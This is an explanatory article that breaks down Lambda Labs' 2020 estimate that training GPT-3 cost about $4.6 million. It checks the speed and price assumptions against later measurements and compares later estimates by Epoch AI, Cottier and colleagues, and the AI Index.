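# Lambda Labs' 2020 estimate that training GPT-3 would cost about $4.6 million

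## How Lambda arrived at $4.6 million

GPT-3 is a language model that the AI company OpenAI described in a paper at the end of May 2020. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and can write by doing this repeatedly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

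On June 3, 2020, within a week of the GPT-3 paper, Lambda published an estimate that one training run of the model would cost about $4.6 million at cloud prices. Lambda rents out GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel and are used to train most large models. The figure spread well beyond Lambda's blog, and the essayist Gwern Branwen soon used it to argue that much larger models were affordable.

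Chuan Li, whom Lambda lists as its Chief Science Officer in *GPT-3 A Hitchhiker's Guide*, made the estimate in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a blog post that walks through the GPT-3 paper and gives the cost only a few lines. Li had to estimate because OpenAI had published the amount of computation but no price. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), reports that a bug left some test material in the training data, and that retraining the model would have cost too much to be feasible. It also puts the energy cost of generating 100 pages of text at a few cents. But it doesn't give a dollar figure for training, the number of GPUs, or the length of the run. It discloses only that OpenAI used V100s, Nvidia's data-center GPU of the time, on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided.

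So Li knew how much arithmetic the run took and had to turn that into money. The general formula is:

cost = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per GPU × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. GPU speed is measured in TFLOPS, or trillions of these operations per second. Dividing the total number of operations by the speed of one GPU gives the GPU time in seconds, and dividing that by 3,600 gives GPU-hours, the number of hours one GPU would have to run. Multiplying the GPU-hours by a cloud provider's hourly list price gives the rental cost.

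The formula doesn't include the number of GPUs, because twice as many GPUs finish in half the time and use the same number of GPU-hours, provided that each one runs as fast in the larger group. An outsider can therefore use the formula without knowing how big the cluster was. In practice, GPUs lose time waiting for each other, so the speed figure has to account for that loss.

### Counting the operations

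Brown and colleagues set out their count of the total in an appendix. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training then adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to make the prediction better. The backward pass needs two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values that each layer hands to the next, and each set takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass did. Forward and backward together therefore cost three times the forward pass, or 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For GPT-3 that makes:

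6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

The total in the appendix is 3.14 × 10²³, because the calculation there uses the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters.

The same rule works for other models if each parameter is counted only for the tokens that pass through it. In Google's T5, each token goes through only half of the network, so Brown and colleagues use 3 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. For the largest T5, which has 11 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, that gives 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a tenth of GPT-3's total.

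The rule leaves out the attention operation, in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones in its window. The compute for those comparisons depends on the length of the window, not the number of parameters, so multiplying by parameters misses it. Brown and colleagues justify the omission by noting that attention typically takes under 10% of the total compute in the models they compare. For GPT-3 the share is probably smaller. With 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a window of 2,048 tokens, full attention would add at most about 4 × 96 × 12,288 × 2,048 ≈ 10 billion FLOP per token to a forward pass of about 350 billion, or about 3%. GPT-3 also used a sparse form of attention, which takes less compute, in alternate layers. The omission lowers the $4.6 million estimate by perhaps $100,000, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

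The paper also gives the total as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so 3,640 of them make 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. This matches the paper's other figure, but the match confirms only the unit conversion. Brown and colleagues calculated both figures from the same product of parameters and tokens, so an error in the rule would affect both.

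An early version of Lambda's post gave the wrong number of training tokens, which is an easy mistake to make. In an archived copy, Li gives GPT-3's training data as 499 billion tokens, the combined size of the datasets. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens, sampled unevenly from those datasets. It used less than half of its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web, and went over Wikipedia more than three times. Li later corrected the number, but the cost estimate is the same in both versions. Using 499 billion tokens would have given about $7.8 million, so Li evidently took the figure of 3.14 × 10²³ operations straight from OpenAI's appendix.

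### Lambda's sum, line by line

With the total in hand, Li needed only a speed and a price, and chose 28 TFLOPS and $1.50 per V100-hour.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds on one GPU | 3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (28 × 10¹²) | 1.12 × 10¹⁰ |
| GPU-hours | ÷ 3,600 | 3.12 million |
| GPU-years | ÷ 8,760 | 355.6, which Li cuts to 355 |
| Back to GPU-hours | 355 × 365 × 24 | 3.11 million |
| Cost | × $1.50 | $4.66 million |

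The last two lines are the calculation in the post's first footnote. Li writes "$4.6M" in some places and "over $4.6M" in another, but both refer to the same estimate. The exact product is $4,664,700, which Li truncated to $4.6 million; rounding would have given $4.7 million. Li writes the total computation as "3.14E23 FLOPS", where the final S must be a plural rather than "per second", since the number is an amount of work.

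### Where the speed came from

Li explains the 28 TFLOPS in a footnote. The V100's theoretical speed is 14 TFLOPS on ordinary 32-bit numbers. Numbers stored in 16 bits take half the space, and the chip can process them twice as fast. Neural networks mostly tolerate the loss of precision, so Li doubled 14 to get 28.

But the V100 also has tensor cores, circuits that multiply matrices much faster than its general arithmetic units, and training consists mostly of matrix multiplication. NVIDIA (2019), the V100's datasheet, gives their peak as 112 TFLOPS on the version of the card rated at 14 TFLOPS for 32-bit arithmetic, an eightfold difference. Li knew of the 112 TFLOPS figure but did not use it, reasoning that even well-optimized programs fall far short of an eightfold gain, usually getting a little under 2x for image models and up to 4x for some language models.

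The 28 TFLOPS figure makes more sense as a guess at the speed a V100 would sustain in practice, a quarter of its tensor-core peak of 112 TFLOPS, than as a limit. Li calls the figure "theoretical" and introduces the estimate with the word "even", which suggests that no real run could cost less. But at the full 112 TFLOPS, the same formula gives about $1.2 million, which is the true minimum at Lambda's price, though no real training run reaches it. As a guess at sustained speed, 28 TFLOPS is reasonable, and the run could have cost more or less than $4.6 million.

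The speed and the price are also for slightly different versions of the V100. The 14 TFLOPS rating is for the version that plugs into a standard PCIe slot, but the machines Lambda rented out had the SXM2 version, which NVIDIA rates at 15.7 TFLOPS. Doubling 15.7 instead of 14 would have lowered the estimate to about $4.2 million.

### Where the price came from

Li describes the price in two ways that don't quite match. In the body of the post, it is the lowest three-year reserved price Lambda could find, meaning the discounted rate for customers who commit to renting for three years. In the first footnote, it is Lambda's own price of $12.00 an hour for a machine with eight V100s, or $1.50 per V100. In *GPT-3, The $4,600,000 Language Model*, the Reddit thread that brought the estimate to machine-learning researchers, the user mippie_moe also gave the price as $1.50 per V100.

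The footnote is more reliable because its price reproduces the published total. Lambda had launched that eight-GPU machine three weeks earlier, on May 13, 2020, at $12.00 an hour. The company stressed in its launch announcement, *Cutting the cost of deep learning*, that customers didn't need a one-year or three-year contract to get this on-demand price. Li may have compared Lambda's rate with other providers' three-year rates and combined the two in one phrase, but the post doesn't make this clear.

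The announcement page now lists a later price of $4.40 an hour, which would put the training run at only $1.7 million. The text beside it still advertises a 51% saving against a competitor's $24.48, which implies an original price of $12.00.

Lambda had a commercial interest in the estimate because it priced GPT-3 with its own product, and one commenter in the Reddit thread called the post an advertisement. This does little harm to the estimate, because Li published the price and anyone can substitute another, which changes the total cost proportionally. In the thread, mippie_moe used the $0.918 an hour that Amazon was then charging for spare V100 capacity, which Amazon could withdraw at any moment, and got about $2.8 million.

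### Two common misreadings

The 355 years is the time a single V100 would need, not the time GPT-3 took to train. With 1,000 GPUs running at the same speed, the work would take about 130 days, and with 10,000 about 13. A GPU-year is best thought of as a unit for adding up work that many GPUs do at once, like a person-year in the budget of a building project. A single GPU could not have trained the model in practice. Li points out that the parameters alone fill 700 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, while the largest GPU memory Li cites was 48 gigabytes, so OpenAI had to split the model across many GPUs.

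The $4.6 million is an outsider's estimate, and the other misreading is to take it for what OpenAI paid. Li worked from the published paper, and wrote that Lambda was still waiting for OpenAI to reveal more about its training infrastructure. OpenAI used Microsoft's cluster, under terms that the paper does not mention. Lambda's machines would have been poorly suited to the job anyway. Each had eight GPUs with 16 gigabytes apiece, so just holding the 700 gigabytes of parameters would have taken six machines, and the network connection between machines peaked at only 10 gigabits per second. A commenter in the thread that mippie_moe started made a similar objection about Amazon's servers, and for that reason called the cost a simple approximation.

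The estimate also covers only a single training run of the largest model, the one people usually mean by GPT-3. OpenAI trained seven smaller versions for the same paper, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues' totals for those seven add up to 4.4 × 10²² FLOP, which would add about $660,000 at Li's speed and price. Experiments, failed runs and salaries would add more, but the paper gives no figures for estimating them.

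## Checking the speed and price assumptions

Li took the total FLOP from OpenAI but had to choose the speed and the price, so those two inputs are the most likely sources of error. OpenAI later released a measured speed, which mostly settles whether Li's speed was accurate. The price is harder to judge because the highest V100 price in 2020 was about four times the lowest.

### The speed OpenAI measured

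In early 2021 OpenAI shared data about the run with researchers, mostly at Google, who were estimating the energy use of large models. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that each V100 ran at 24.6 TFLOPS when training GPT-3. At that speed the run takes 3.55 million GPU-hours instead of Lambda's 3.11 million, and costs about $5.3 million at Lambda's price of $1.50 per GPU-hour. Li assumed a speed that was 14% too high, which made the cost estimate about 12% too low.

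The same paper lists 10,000 V100s, 14.8 days and 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity for GPT-3. Patterson and colleagues needed a GPU count for their table, so they took the 10,000 from an Nvidia press release and calculated the 14.8 days from it. OpenAI supplied only the speed, the total FLOP, the power draw (330 watts per GPU, including its share of the host machine) and the data center's 10% overhead for things like cooling. The energy figure is also calculated, as 3.546 million GPU-hours × 0.33 kilowatts × 1.10 = 1,287 megawatt-hours, and doesn't depend on the number of GPUs assumed.

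The figure of 10,000 GPUs may well be too high. Brown and colleagues wrote that OpenAI used part of Microsoft's cluster, so if the whole cluster had 10,000 GPUs, the run used fewer and took longer. This affects any claim about how long GPT-3 took to train, but not the cost estimate.

The check depends on one number, 24.6 TFLOPS, which OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever shared privately. It is unclear from the paper whether this is an average over the whole run or the speed while everything was working. If it excludes interruptions, crashes and restarts would add GPU-hours, and $5.3 million is a little low.

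### Tensor cores and utilization

Utilization is the speed a chip achieves in training as a share of its theoretical peak. The V100's peak using its tensor cores is 112 TFLOPS on the PCIe card and 125 on the SXM2 version. Patterson and colleagues use 125, which puts GPT-3's utilization at about 20%.

Each tensor core multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds a third in one clock cycle, but it doesn't speed up the other steps of training. If a program spends 80% of its time on matrix multiplications and tensor cores make them eight times faster, the total time falls to 20% + 10% = 30% of the original, so the program runs about 3.3 times faster. Time that GPUs spend waiting for memory or for each other reduces the speedup further.

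In a footnote, Li expected gains of about 2x to 4x, which correspond to roughly 28 to 56 TFLOPS. The upper figure would have halved the estimate to $2.3 million. But Li tied the 4x gain to language models with "high sparsity", and GPT-3 uses all of its parameters for every token, so the lower end was the safer choice. The measured speed was 1.76 times the 32-bit rating.

Li's speed estimate was close because two errors nearly cancelled. Li used a peak speed about a quarter of the real one, then assumed that the GPUs would run at 100% of it. OpenAI's GPUs ran at about a fifth of their real peak, close to the speed Li assumed. The footnote shows that this wasn't pure luck, but the method of doubling the 32-bit rating does not carry over to other chips.

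Nvidia's next data-center GPU, the A100, is a good test of Li's rule. Its ordinary 32-bit rating is 19.5 TFLOPS, which the rule would double to 39. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) cites a throughput of 150 TFLOPS per A100 for BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3. The rule would therefore have overstated BLOOM's cost almost fourfold.

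BLOOM's utilization was 48%, and 20% looks low compared with most other large runs. Four Google models in Patterson and colleagues' comparison reached 28% to 39% on Google's TPU v3 chips. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, reached 52% on 3,072 GPUs with a trillion-parameter model by combining several ways of dividing the work. These runs used different chips and later software, so they don't prove that OpenAI could have done the same in 2020. But assuming 50% for GPT-3, as was normal a year or two later, would have lowered the estimate to $2.1 million.

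### What a V100 cost to rent

Three prices date from the weeks around Lambda's post: Lambda's own $1.50, the $0.918 spot price that mippie_moe quoted, and a competitor's $24.48 an hour for eight GPUs, which Lambda cited in its launch announcement. The competitor's price comes to $3.06 per V100-hour and matches the on-demand price of the equivalent machine on AWS's product page, *Amazon EC2 P3 Instances*. The other prices below come from that AWS page, Google Cloud's *GPU pricing*, and CloudPrice's *Standard ND40rs v2*, a third-party listing for a Microsoft machine. These pages are all later or undated.

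| Rental terms | Price per V100-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, spot | $0.92 | mippie_moe, June 2020 |
| Amazon, three-year commitment | $1.05 | AWS, undated |
| Google, three-year commitment | $1.12 | Google Cloud, undated |
| Lambda, on demand | $1.50 | Lambda, May 2020 |
| Amazon, one-year commitment | $1.99 | AWS, undated |
| Google, on demand | $2.48 | Google Cloud, undated |
| Microsoft, on demand, fast network | $2.75 | CloudPrice, undated |
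| Amazon, on demand | $3.06 | Lambda, May 2020 |
| Amazon, on demand, fast network | $3.90 | AWS, undated |

Google's prices are for the GPU alone, and the customer pays for the host machine separately.

The undated Amazon prices are probably close to those of 2020. The on-demand price on the later page is the same as in May 2020, and the company had already cut its three-year V100 rates by 15% in most regions in December 2018, according to AWS's *EC2 P3dn GPU Instances with 100 Gbps Networking & Local NVMe Storage*. If the $1.05 rate applied in June 2020, Li's post was wrong to imply that $1.50 was the lowest three-year price on the market. At Li's speed, the $1.05 rate would have given a cost of $3.3 million.

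To get a three-year price, the customer must pay for the GPUs around the clock for three years, a condition the formula leaves out. A company that bought exactly 3.55 million GPU-hours this way would rent 135 V100s and wait three years for its model. To finish in 15 days, it would have to rent 10,000 V100s for the full three years, at a total of about $276 million, and find other work for them after training. The low rate therefore makes sense only for a company that will keep its GPUs busy anyway.

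Cottier and colleagues use prices for three-year commitments by default, even for developers who commit for less time. They asked several cloud providers for custom quotes and found that large customers can negotiate well below list prices. A few quotes are weak evidence, but they suggest that $3.06 is too high for a customer of OpenAI's size and that $1.50 is a fair guess.

### Why spot prices don't fit this run

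The $0.918 spot price is 70% below Amazon's on-demand price, and at the measured speed it would cut the cost of the run to about $3.3 million. Other providers offered similar discounts. Cloudmaven's *Compute power in the cloud*, an undated guide from the V100 era, lists $0.61 for Microsoft and $0.84 for Google.

But Amazon can take a spot machine back at any time, and GPT-3's training needed all of its machines at once. Each GPU holds a piece of the model and waits for results from the others. A commenter in the thread that mippie_moe started explained that, with the usual software, losing one machine out of 50 brings the whole job down. Ten thousand GPUs fill 1,250 eight-GPU machines. If Amazon reclaimed each machine only once a month on average, the cluster would lose one about every 35 minutes. Each time, the engineers would have to find a replacement, reload the last saved copy of the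 model and repeat the work done since that save.

Spot machines can work well for smaller jobs. *Analysis and Exploitation of Dynamic Pricing in the Public Cloud* (2020) found that moving a training job between machines costs little, and that moving it to get the best price can cut costs by up to 3.5x. But finding somewhere to move a job is much harder when it needs a thousand linked machines. Zhifei Li, Tian Xia and colleagues (2026) still find that spot machines are 3 to 10 times cheaper than on-demand ones, but that their supply is so unpredictable that jobs miss their deadlines.

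### How much each input matters

The table below gives the cost of the run, in millions of dollars, at three speeds and three prices. These costs are new calculations, not published estimates, and all use the same formula and OpenAI's figure of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Speed per V100 | $1.05 (three-year) | $1.50 (Lambda) | $3.06 (Amazon, on demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 TFLOPS (measured) | 3.7 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
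| 28 TFLOPS (Li's guess) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| 62.5 TFLOPS (50% of peak) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

Price affects the estimate more than speed does. Going from the cheapest column to the most expensive nearly triples the cost, while going from the fastest row to the slowest multiplies it by 2.5. Because OpenAI has now given a speed, only the top row is plausible for GPT-3, so nearly all of the remaining uncertainty is about price.

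For most models, GPU-hours are more uncertain than price because the developer doesn't publish the training speed. Cottier and colleagues, who base costs on hardware purchase prices instead of rental rates, estimate that GPU-hours are uncertain by about a factor of three and GPU prices by about a factor of two.

### Memory and the network

Pricing the training run by the GPU-hour assumes that any GPUs will do, but the model has to be spread over many GPUs that constantly exchange data. The 700 gigabytes that Li calculated cover only the parameters at 32-bit precision. Training also stores a gradient for each parameter (the direction in which to change it), and Adam, the training algorithm OpenAI used, keeps two running averages for each parameter. At 32 bits each, the parameters, gradients and averages take up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill 175 of Lambda's 16-gigabyte GPUs before counting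 any intermediate results.

Earlier training results support the same conclusion. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes training language models on V100s with 32 gigabytes of memory each. A model with 1.2 billion parameters fit on one GPU, but a model with 8 billion needed eight. At that ratio, GPT-3 would need 150 to 175 of these 32-gigabyte GPUs for a single copy.

The GPUs also need fast links. OpenAI split individual matrix multiplications between GPUs, which have to combine their partial results in every layer, and put different layers on different GPUs. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would also hold dozens of copies of the model, each working on different text, and the copies have to average their gradients after every training step.

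By a rough calculation, a slow network would delay training most on a large cluster. GPT-3 trained on about 3.2 million tokens per step, for about 94,000 steps. On 10,000 GPUs, each step takes about 14 seconds. If one copy of the model fills 22 of Lambda's machines, each machine has to send about 16 gigabytes of gradients, at 16 bits per number. Sending them once takes 13 seconds over Lambda's 10-gigabit connection, almost as long as the step, and 1.3 seconds over a 100-gigabit connection. With only 1,000 GPUs, each step takes over two minutes, so the slow connection matters much less, but the run takes five months.

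Suitable machines were available to rent. Each of Microsoft's had eight V100s with 32 gigabytes of memory apiece and a 100-gigabit InfiniBand connection, and they went on general sale in March 2020, according to Microsoft Azure's *NDv2-Series VMs are now Generally Available* (2020). Amazon had offered a similar machine since December 2018. The commenter who told mippie_moe that the model could not run on any server Amazon offered was right about a single server, but overlooked that many could be linked. Servers in the *Megatron-LM* cluster, however, exchanged data eight times as fast as these machines.

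Amazon's V100 machine with the faster network costs 28% more than its ordinary one on demand and 15% more with a three-year commitment, though it also has twice the GPU memory. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the network between servers makes up about 19% of the hardware cost for a company building its own cluster. At Amazon's three-year rate for the better-connected machine, about $1.21 per GPU-hour, and OpenAI's measured speed, training GPT-3 would cost $4.3 million. That is close to Lambda's figure, but for a machine much better suited to the job.

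### Checks for a new estimate

Anyone who redoes the calculation for another model should first check the peak speed, because datasheets list several. The V100 alone has peak speeds of 14, 28, 112 and 125 TFLOPS, depending on the version, the number format and whether tensor cores are used. Datasheets for newer Nvidia chips often also list double the normal tensor-core speed, which applies only when half of the numbers in a matrix are zeros. Estimates for ordinary training should use the normal tensor-core speed.

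The next assumption to check is utilization. The best basis for it is a measured speed from a similar run on the same chip. Without one, trying a range, such as 20% to 50%, is safer than picking a single value. An estimate that gives no utilization may be based on 100%.

The price should be tied to a date, a rental commitment and a machine capable of the training run. If the rate requires a three-year commitment, the estimator should ask who pays for the GPUs after the run ends. If the rate is for a machine with a slow network, that machine may not reach the speed assumed earlier, so the price and speed must be for the same hardware.

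## Later estimates of GPT-3's cost and what they count

Published estimates of GPT-3's cost range from about $1 million to $49 million. They are based on almost the same number of operations, so most of the spread comes from which costs each one includes. Renting GPUs for one training run costs more than the depreciation on GPUs already owned, and a whole research project costs more than its final training run.

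Ben Cottier worked on all of the later estimates, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be. He published the first in December 2022, as a research fellow at the think tank Rethink Priorities, and then moved to Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) followed a month later. Epoch AI also supplied the training costs in Stanford University's yearly survey, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), and Cottier and colleagues extended that work in their 2024 paper.

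| What it counts | Author and date | Method | Figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, rented | Li, June 2020 | Lambda's on-demand price | $4.6 million | None given |
| Final run, rented | AI Index, 2024 | Past cloud prices | $4.3 million | None given |
| Final run, "actual" compute cost | Cottier, December 2022 | Probably on-demand rental prices | $12 million | $5–33 million |
| Final run, GPUs only | Epoch AI, January 2023 | GPU price spread over two years | $1.1 million | $0.4–11 million |
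| Final run, hardware and energy | New calculation, method of Cottier and colleagues | Loss of hardware value during the run | About $2 million | $0.6–8 million |
| Buying 10,000 V100s with servers and network | New calculation, method of Cottier and colleagues | Purchase prices | $240 million | $120–480 million |
| Hardware for the whole project | Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of value, with experiments | $4 million | Shown only on a chart |
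| All compute for the whole project | Cottier, December 2022 | $12 million estimate, scaled up for experiments | $49 million | $15–130 million |

### Renting the GPUs

The AI Index gives GPT-3's training cost as $4,324,883, although the inputs justify only about two significant figures. Epoch AI calculated the figure by multiplying GPU-hours by a cloud price from the time. The researchers looked for prices from each developer's most likely cloud provider, which for OpenAI was Microsoft, and chose the one closest to the date when the developer would have obtained the chips. If they had no such price, they used one from another date or for a similar chip. By default, they used the rate for a three-year commitment.

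The AI Index's $4.3 million works out to about $1.22 per V100-hour over the run's 3.55 million GPU-hours. The AI Index adjusts its costs for inflation, so the actual 2020 price was probably a little lower. Lambda's $4.6 million estimate is close to the $4.3 million because Li assumed fewer GPU-hours but a higher price per hour.

Epoch AI's researchers think that rental prices overstate what large developers pay, because these developers often own their hardware or have a private deal with a cloud company, and list prices include the provider's profit. They noted that in 2022 Google Cloud took 37% off the price of its TPU v4 chips for a one-year commitment and 55% off for three years, and presumably still made money. They concluded that estimates based on on-demand prices, including Lambda's, were at least twice the developer's true cost. This argument applies less to Lambda's estimate than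 to the others, because the $1.50 rate Lambda used was already about half of Amazon's on-demand price.

In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) point out that rental prices already include energy and networking, which makes them simpler to use. Their rental-based estimates were on average about twice their hardware-based ones, but the gap varied widely. The two methods gave $78 million and $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and $191 million and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The gap is larger for Gemini Ultra because Google designs its own chips and gets them for far less than its cloud customers pay.

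### Charging for the hardware the run used up

A GPU is still worth something after a training run, so an owner can charge the run only for the value lost while it lasted. Cottier and colleagues call this the amortized cost, and calculate it as:

amortized cost = value per GPU at the start × GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.322

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.322 is the yearly rate at which hardware loses value. The researchers based that rate on how quickly new GPUs improve in computation per dollar. At that rate, a GPU is worth about 72% of its original price after a year.

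They show GPT-3's result only as a point on a chart, but their inputs are enough to redo the calculation:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one V100 in May 2018 | | $11,458 |
| Add a share of the server | × 1.69 | $19,400 |
| Add a share of the network | × 1.23 | $23,800 |
| Value in early March 2020 | × 0.58 | $13,800 |
| Value lost per GPU-hour | × 0.322 ÷ 8,760 | $0.51 |
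| Value lost in the run | × 3.55 million | $1.8 million |

The 1.69 comes from comparing the price of Nvidia's own eight-GPU server with the price of eight V100s. The 1.23 adds the cost of the network between servers, which is 19% of the total. The 0.58 accounts for 1.7 years of lost value. Cottier and colleagues assume that buyers receive a GPU 90 days after its release, which puts delivery in June 2018, and that developers finish training 60 days before they publish.

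Electricity adds a little to the cost. Epoch AI estimated $167,310 by multiplying the run's 1,287 megawatt-hours by an average US price of $0.13 per kilowatt-hour. Cottier and colleagues used the lower industrial price. The total is a little under $2 million with either price.

One published number allows a rough check. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of the whole GPT-3 project at $4 million and assume that a project typically uses 2.2 times the compute of its final run. Dividing $4 million by 2.2 gives $1.8 million for the final run. The match is only approximate, because the $4 million is rounded and the paper's charts use 2023 dollars. The check also tests only the arithmetic, since both numbers come from the same method.

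For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which for GPT-3 is roughly $0.6 million to $8 million. GPT-3's range should be narrower than that, because OpenAI's measured speed mostly determines the GPU-hours. Changing the depreciation rate within reasonable limits moved the paper's estimates by only 10% to 15% on average, because hardware that loses value faster is also worth less when training starts.

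Epoch AI's January 2023 report used a simpler version of the method. It spread a V100 price of $9,030 evenly over two years of constant use, or $0.52 per hour, and assumed 35% utilization for every model in its dataset. At 35% of the V100's peak of 112 TFLOPS, training GPT-3 takes 2.2 million GPU-hours, which reproduces the published estimate of $1.1 million. At the speed OpenAI measured, the same hourly price gives $1.8 million.

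The two versions agree once the speed is corrected, though partly by chance. The 2023 report left out servers and networking, which make up about half of the purchase price in the 2024 paper, but it also wrote off the GPUs much faster, which offset the omission.

### Do hardware-based estimates come out too low?

Cottier and colleagues tested both methods on two models, OPT-175B and BLOOM, whose developers had disclosed the hardware and some cost information. Meta built OPT-175B to replicate GPT-3, and a French government grant helped pay for BLOOM.

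| Model | Cost from the developers' information | Rental method | Hardware method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |
| BLOOM | About $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8 million |

The hardware method underestimated the cost both times, by almost two thirds for OPT-175B. This comparison covers only two models, and the costs used to check the method are rough. BLOOM's $1.2 million, for example, comes from applying the final run's 37% share of the project's energy use to a €3 million grant. But an underestimate makes sense, because the method leaves out the data center building, maintenance, operating staff and interest on loans.

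Cottier and colleagues still recommend the hardware method for the largest models. For GPT-3, $2 million is probably low even as an estimate of what the run cost the owner of the machines. That owner was presumably Microsoft, so the figure does not estimate what OpenAI paid.

### Buying the cluster

Buying 10,000 V100s would have cost about $240 million, at $23,800 each including servers and networking. That is about 130 times the amortized cost, meaning the part of the hardware's value that the training run used up. Cottier and colleagues use acquisition cost to show how much capital a newcomer needs, and amortized cost to study the economics of training over a longer period.

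Acquisition cost is also the only one of these measures that depends directly on the size of the cluster. With 1,000 GPUs, the purchase price drops to $24 million, while the amortized cost hardly changes. Cottier and colleagues consider their acquisition costs accurate to within a factor of two for GPUs, but the number of GPUs OpenAI used is a larger source of uncertainty for GPT-3.

### The whole project

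Before a final run, researchers train smaller models, test settings and lose some runs to failures. Cottier and colleagues estimate that total compute is 2.2 times that of the final run, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 4.

The evidence for this multiplier is thin but fairly consistent. GPT-3's smaller published versions add 14% to the compute of the main run, so the multiplier is at least 1.14. OPT-175B's developers put their total at roughly twice the cost of the largest run. BLOOM's smaller models took about 63% of that project's compute, which implies a multiplier of 2.7. By one estimate, Meta uses half as much of its AI infrastructure for experimentation as for training, which implies a multiplier of 1.5. Applying the median multiplier to Lambda's figure gives about $10 million for all of the project's compute at rental prices.

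Staff are the other large cost. Cottier and colleagues counted 25 contributors to GPT-3. They assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of their working time on the project and that a full-time researcher cost about $330,000 a year including equity, which comes to around $1.7 million per year of development. Both assumptions are rough. The range for working time is 5% to 80%, and the pay data come largely from Google, while OpenAI in 2020 was a young company whose equity was hard to value.

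Across GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, staff made up 29% to 49% of development cost, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy 2% to 6%. If GPT-3's hardware share falls in that range, its $4 million hardware cost puts the total at about $6 million to $9 million. When equity is excluded, the staff share drops to between 19% and 33%.

These percentages depend heavily on how the estimator prices compute. In 2022, Cottier put compute at 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries for models like GPT-3. The difference is due in large part to the much higher compute costs used in that earlier work.

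### Why Cottier's first estimate was so high

In December 2022, Cottier estimated that the final run cost $12 million, nearly three times Lambda's figure and about eleven times the figure Epoch AI published a month later. The model behind the estimate works like Lambda's formula but adds a discount for customers who commit in advance or own their hardware. At 3.55 million GPU-hours, $12 million is $3.38 per GPU-hour. Amazon charged $3.06 to $3.90 per hour for on-demand V100s, so the estimate appears to include little or no discount.

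Two changes account for the drop to $1.1 million. Replacing $3.38 with $0.52 per hour lowers the cost by a factor of 6.6, and assuming 35% utilization instead of the measured figure of about 20% lowers it by another factor of 1.6. Epoch AI says it changed the price because reported hardware prices seemed a better guide to the original developer's true cost than on-demand cloud prices. The change in utilization was a side effect of using one figure for all models, and it was a mistake for GPT-3.

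Other people's estimates were so much higher than those in the 2023 report that Cottier doubled the report's results to get a best guess, with a 90% range of 0.4 to 10 times the original. For GPT-3, this gives about $2.2 million, with a range of $0.4 million to $11 million, which overlaps with the earlier range of $5 million to $33 million.

To estimate the cost of the whole project at $49 million, Cottier multiplied the $12 million estimate for the final run by about three, with a range of two to five, based on intuition and one expert's opinion. Multiplying by three gives only $36 million. The published figure is probably higher because it is the mean of a simulation in which a few very expensive outcomes pull up the average. If both inputs follow lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail, their product has a mean of about $50 million and a median closer to $40 million.

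The $12 million figure is harder to defend than the other final-run figure. It fits a customer paying Amazon's full price, but OpenAI used Microsoft's machines.

### What it cost to repeat GPT-3

OPT-175B, which Meta released in May 2022, offers the best evidence because its developers kept a public logbook. They recorded a cost of about $2,500 an hour, and the run took 793.5 hours. Cottier and colleagues multiply these figures to get $1.98 million.

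Most of the saving came from the hardware. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which has a peak of 312 TFLOPS compared with the V100's 125, and reached 47% utilization. Each GPU therefore worked about six times as fast as OpenAI's had, and by 2022 Google Cloud rented out the two chips at similar prices. Cottier called the replication seven times cheaper than the original, based on the $12 million estimate for GPT-3. At Lambda's price and the measured speed, GPT-3 would have cost $5.3 million, which makes the replication 2.7 times cheaper.

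Meta also probably did not get an equally good model for the money. Cottier later wrote that OPT-175B probably should not have counted as a successful replication of GPT-3.

A cheaper way to reach GPT-3's level is to train a smaller model on more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, while developing a model called Chinchilla, fitted a formula for a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

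loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

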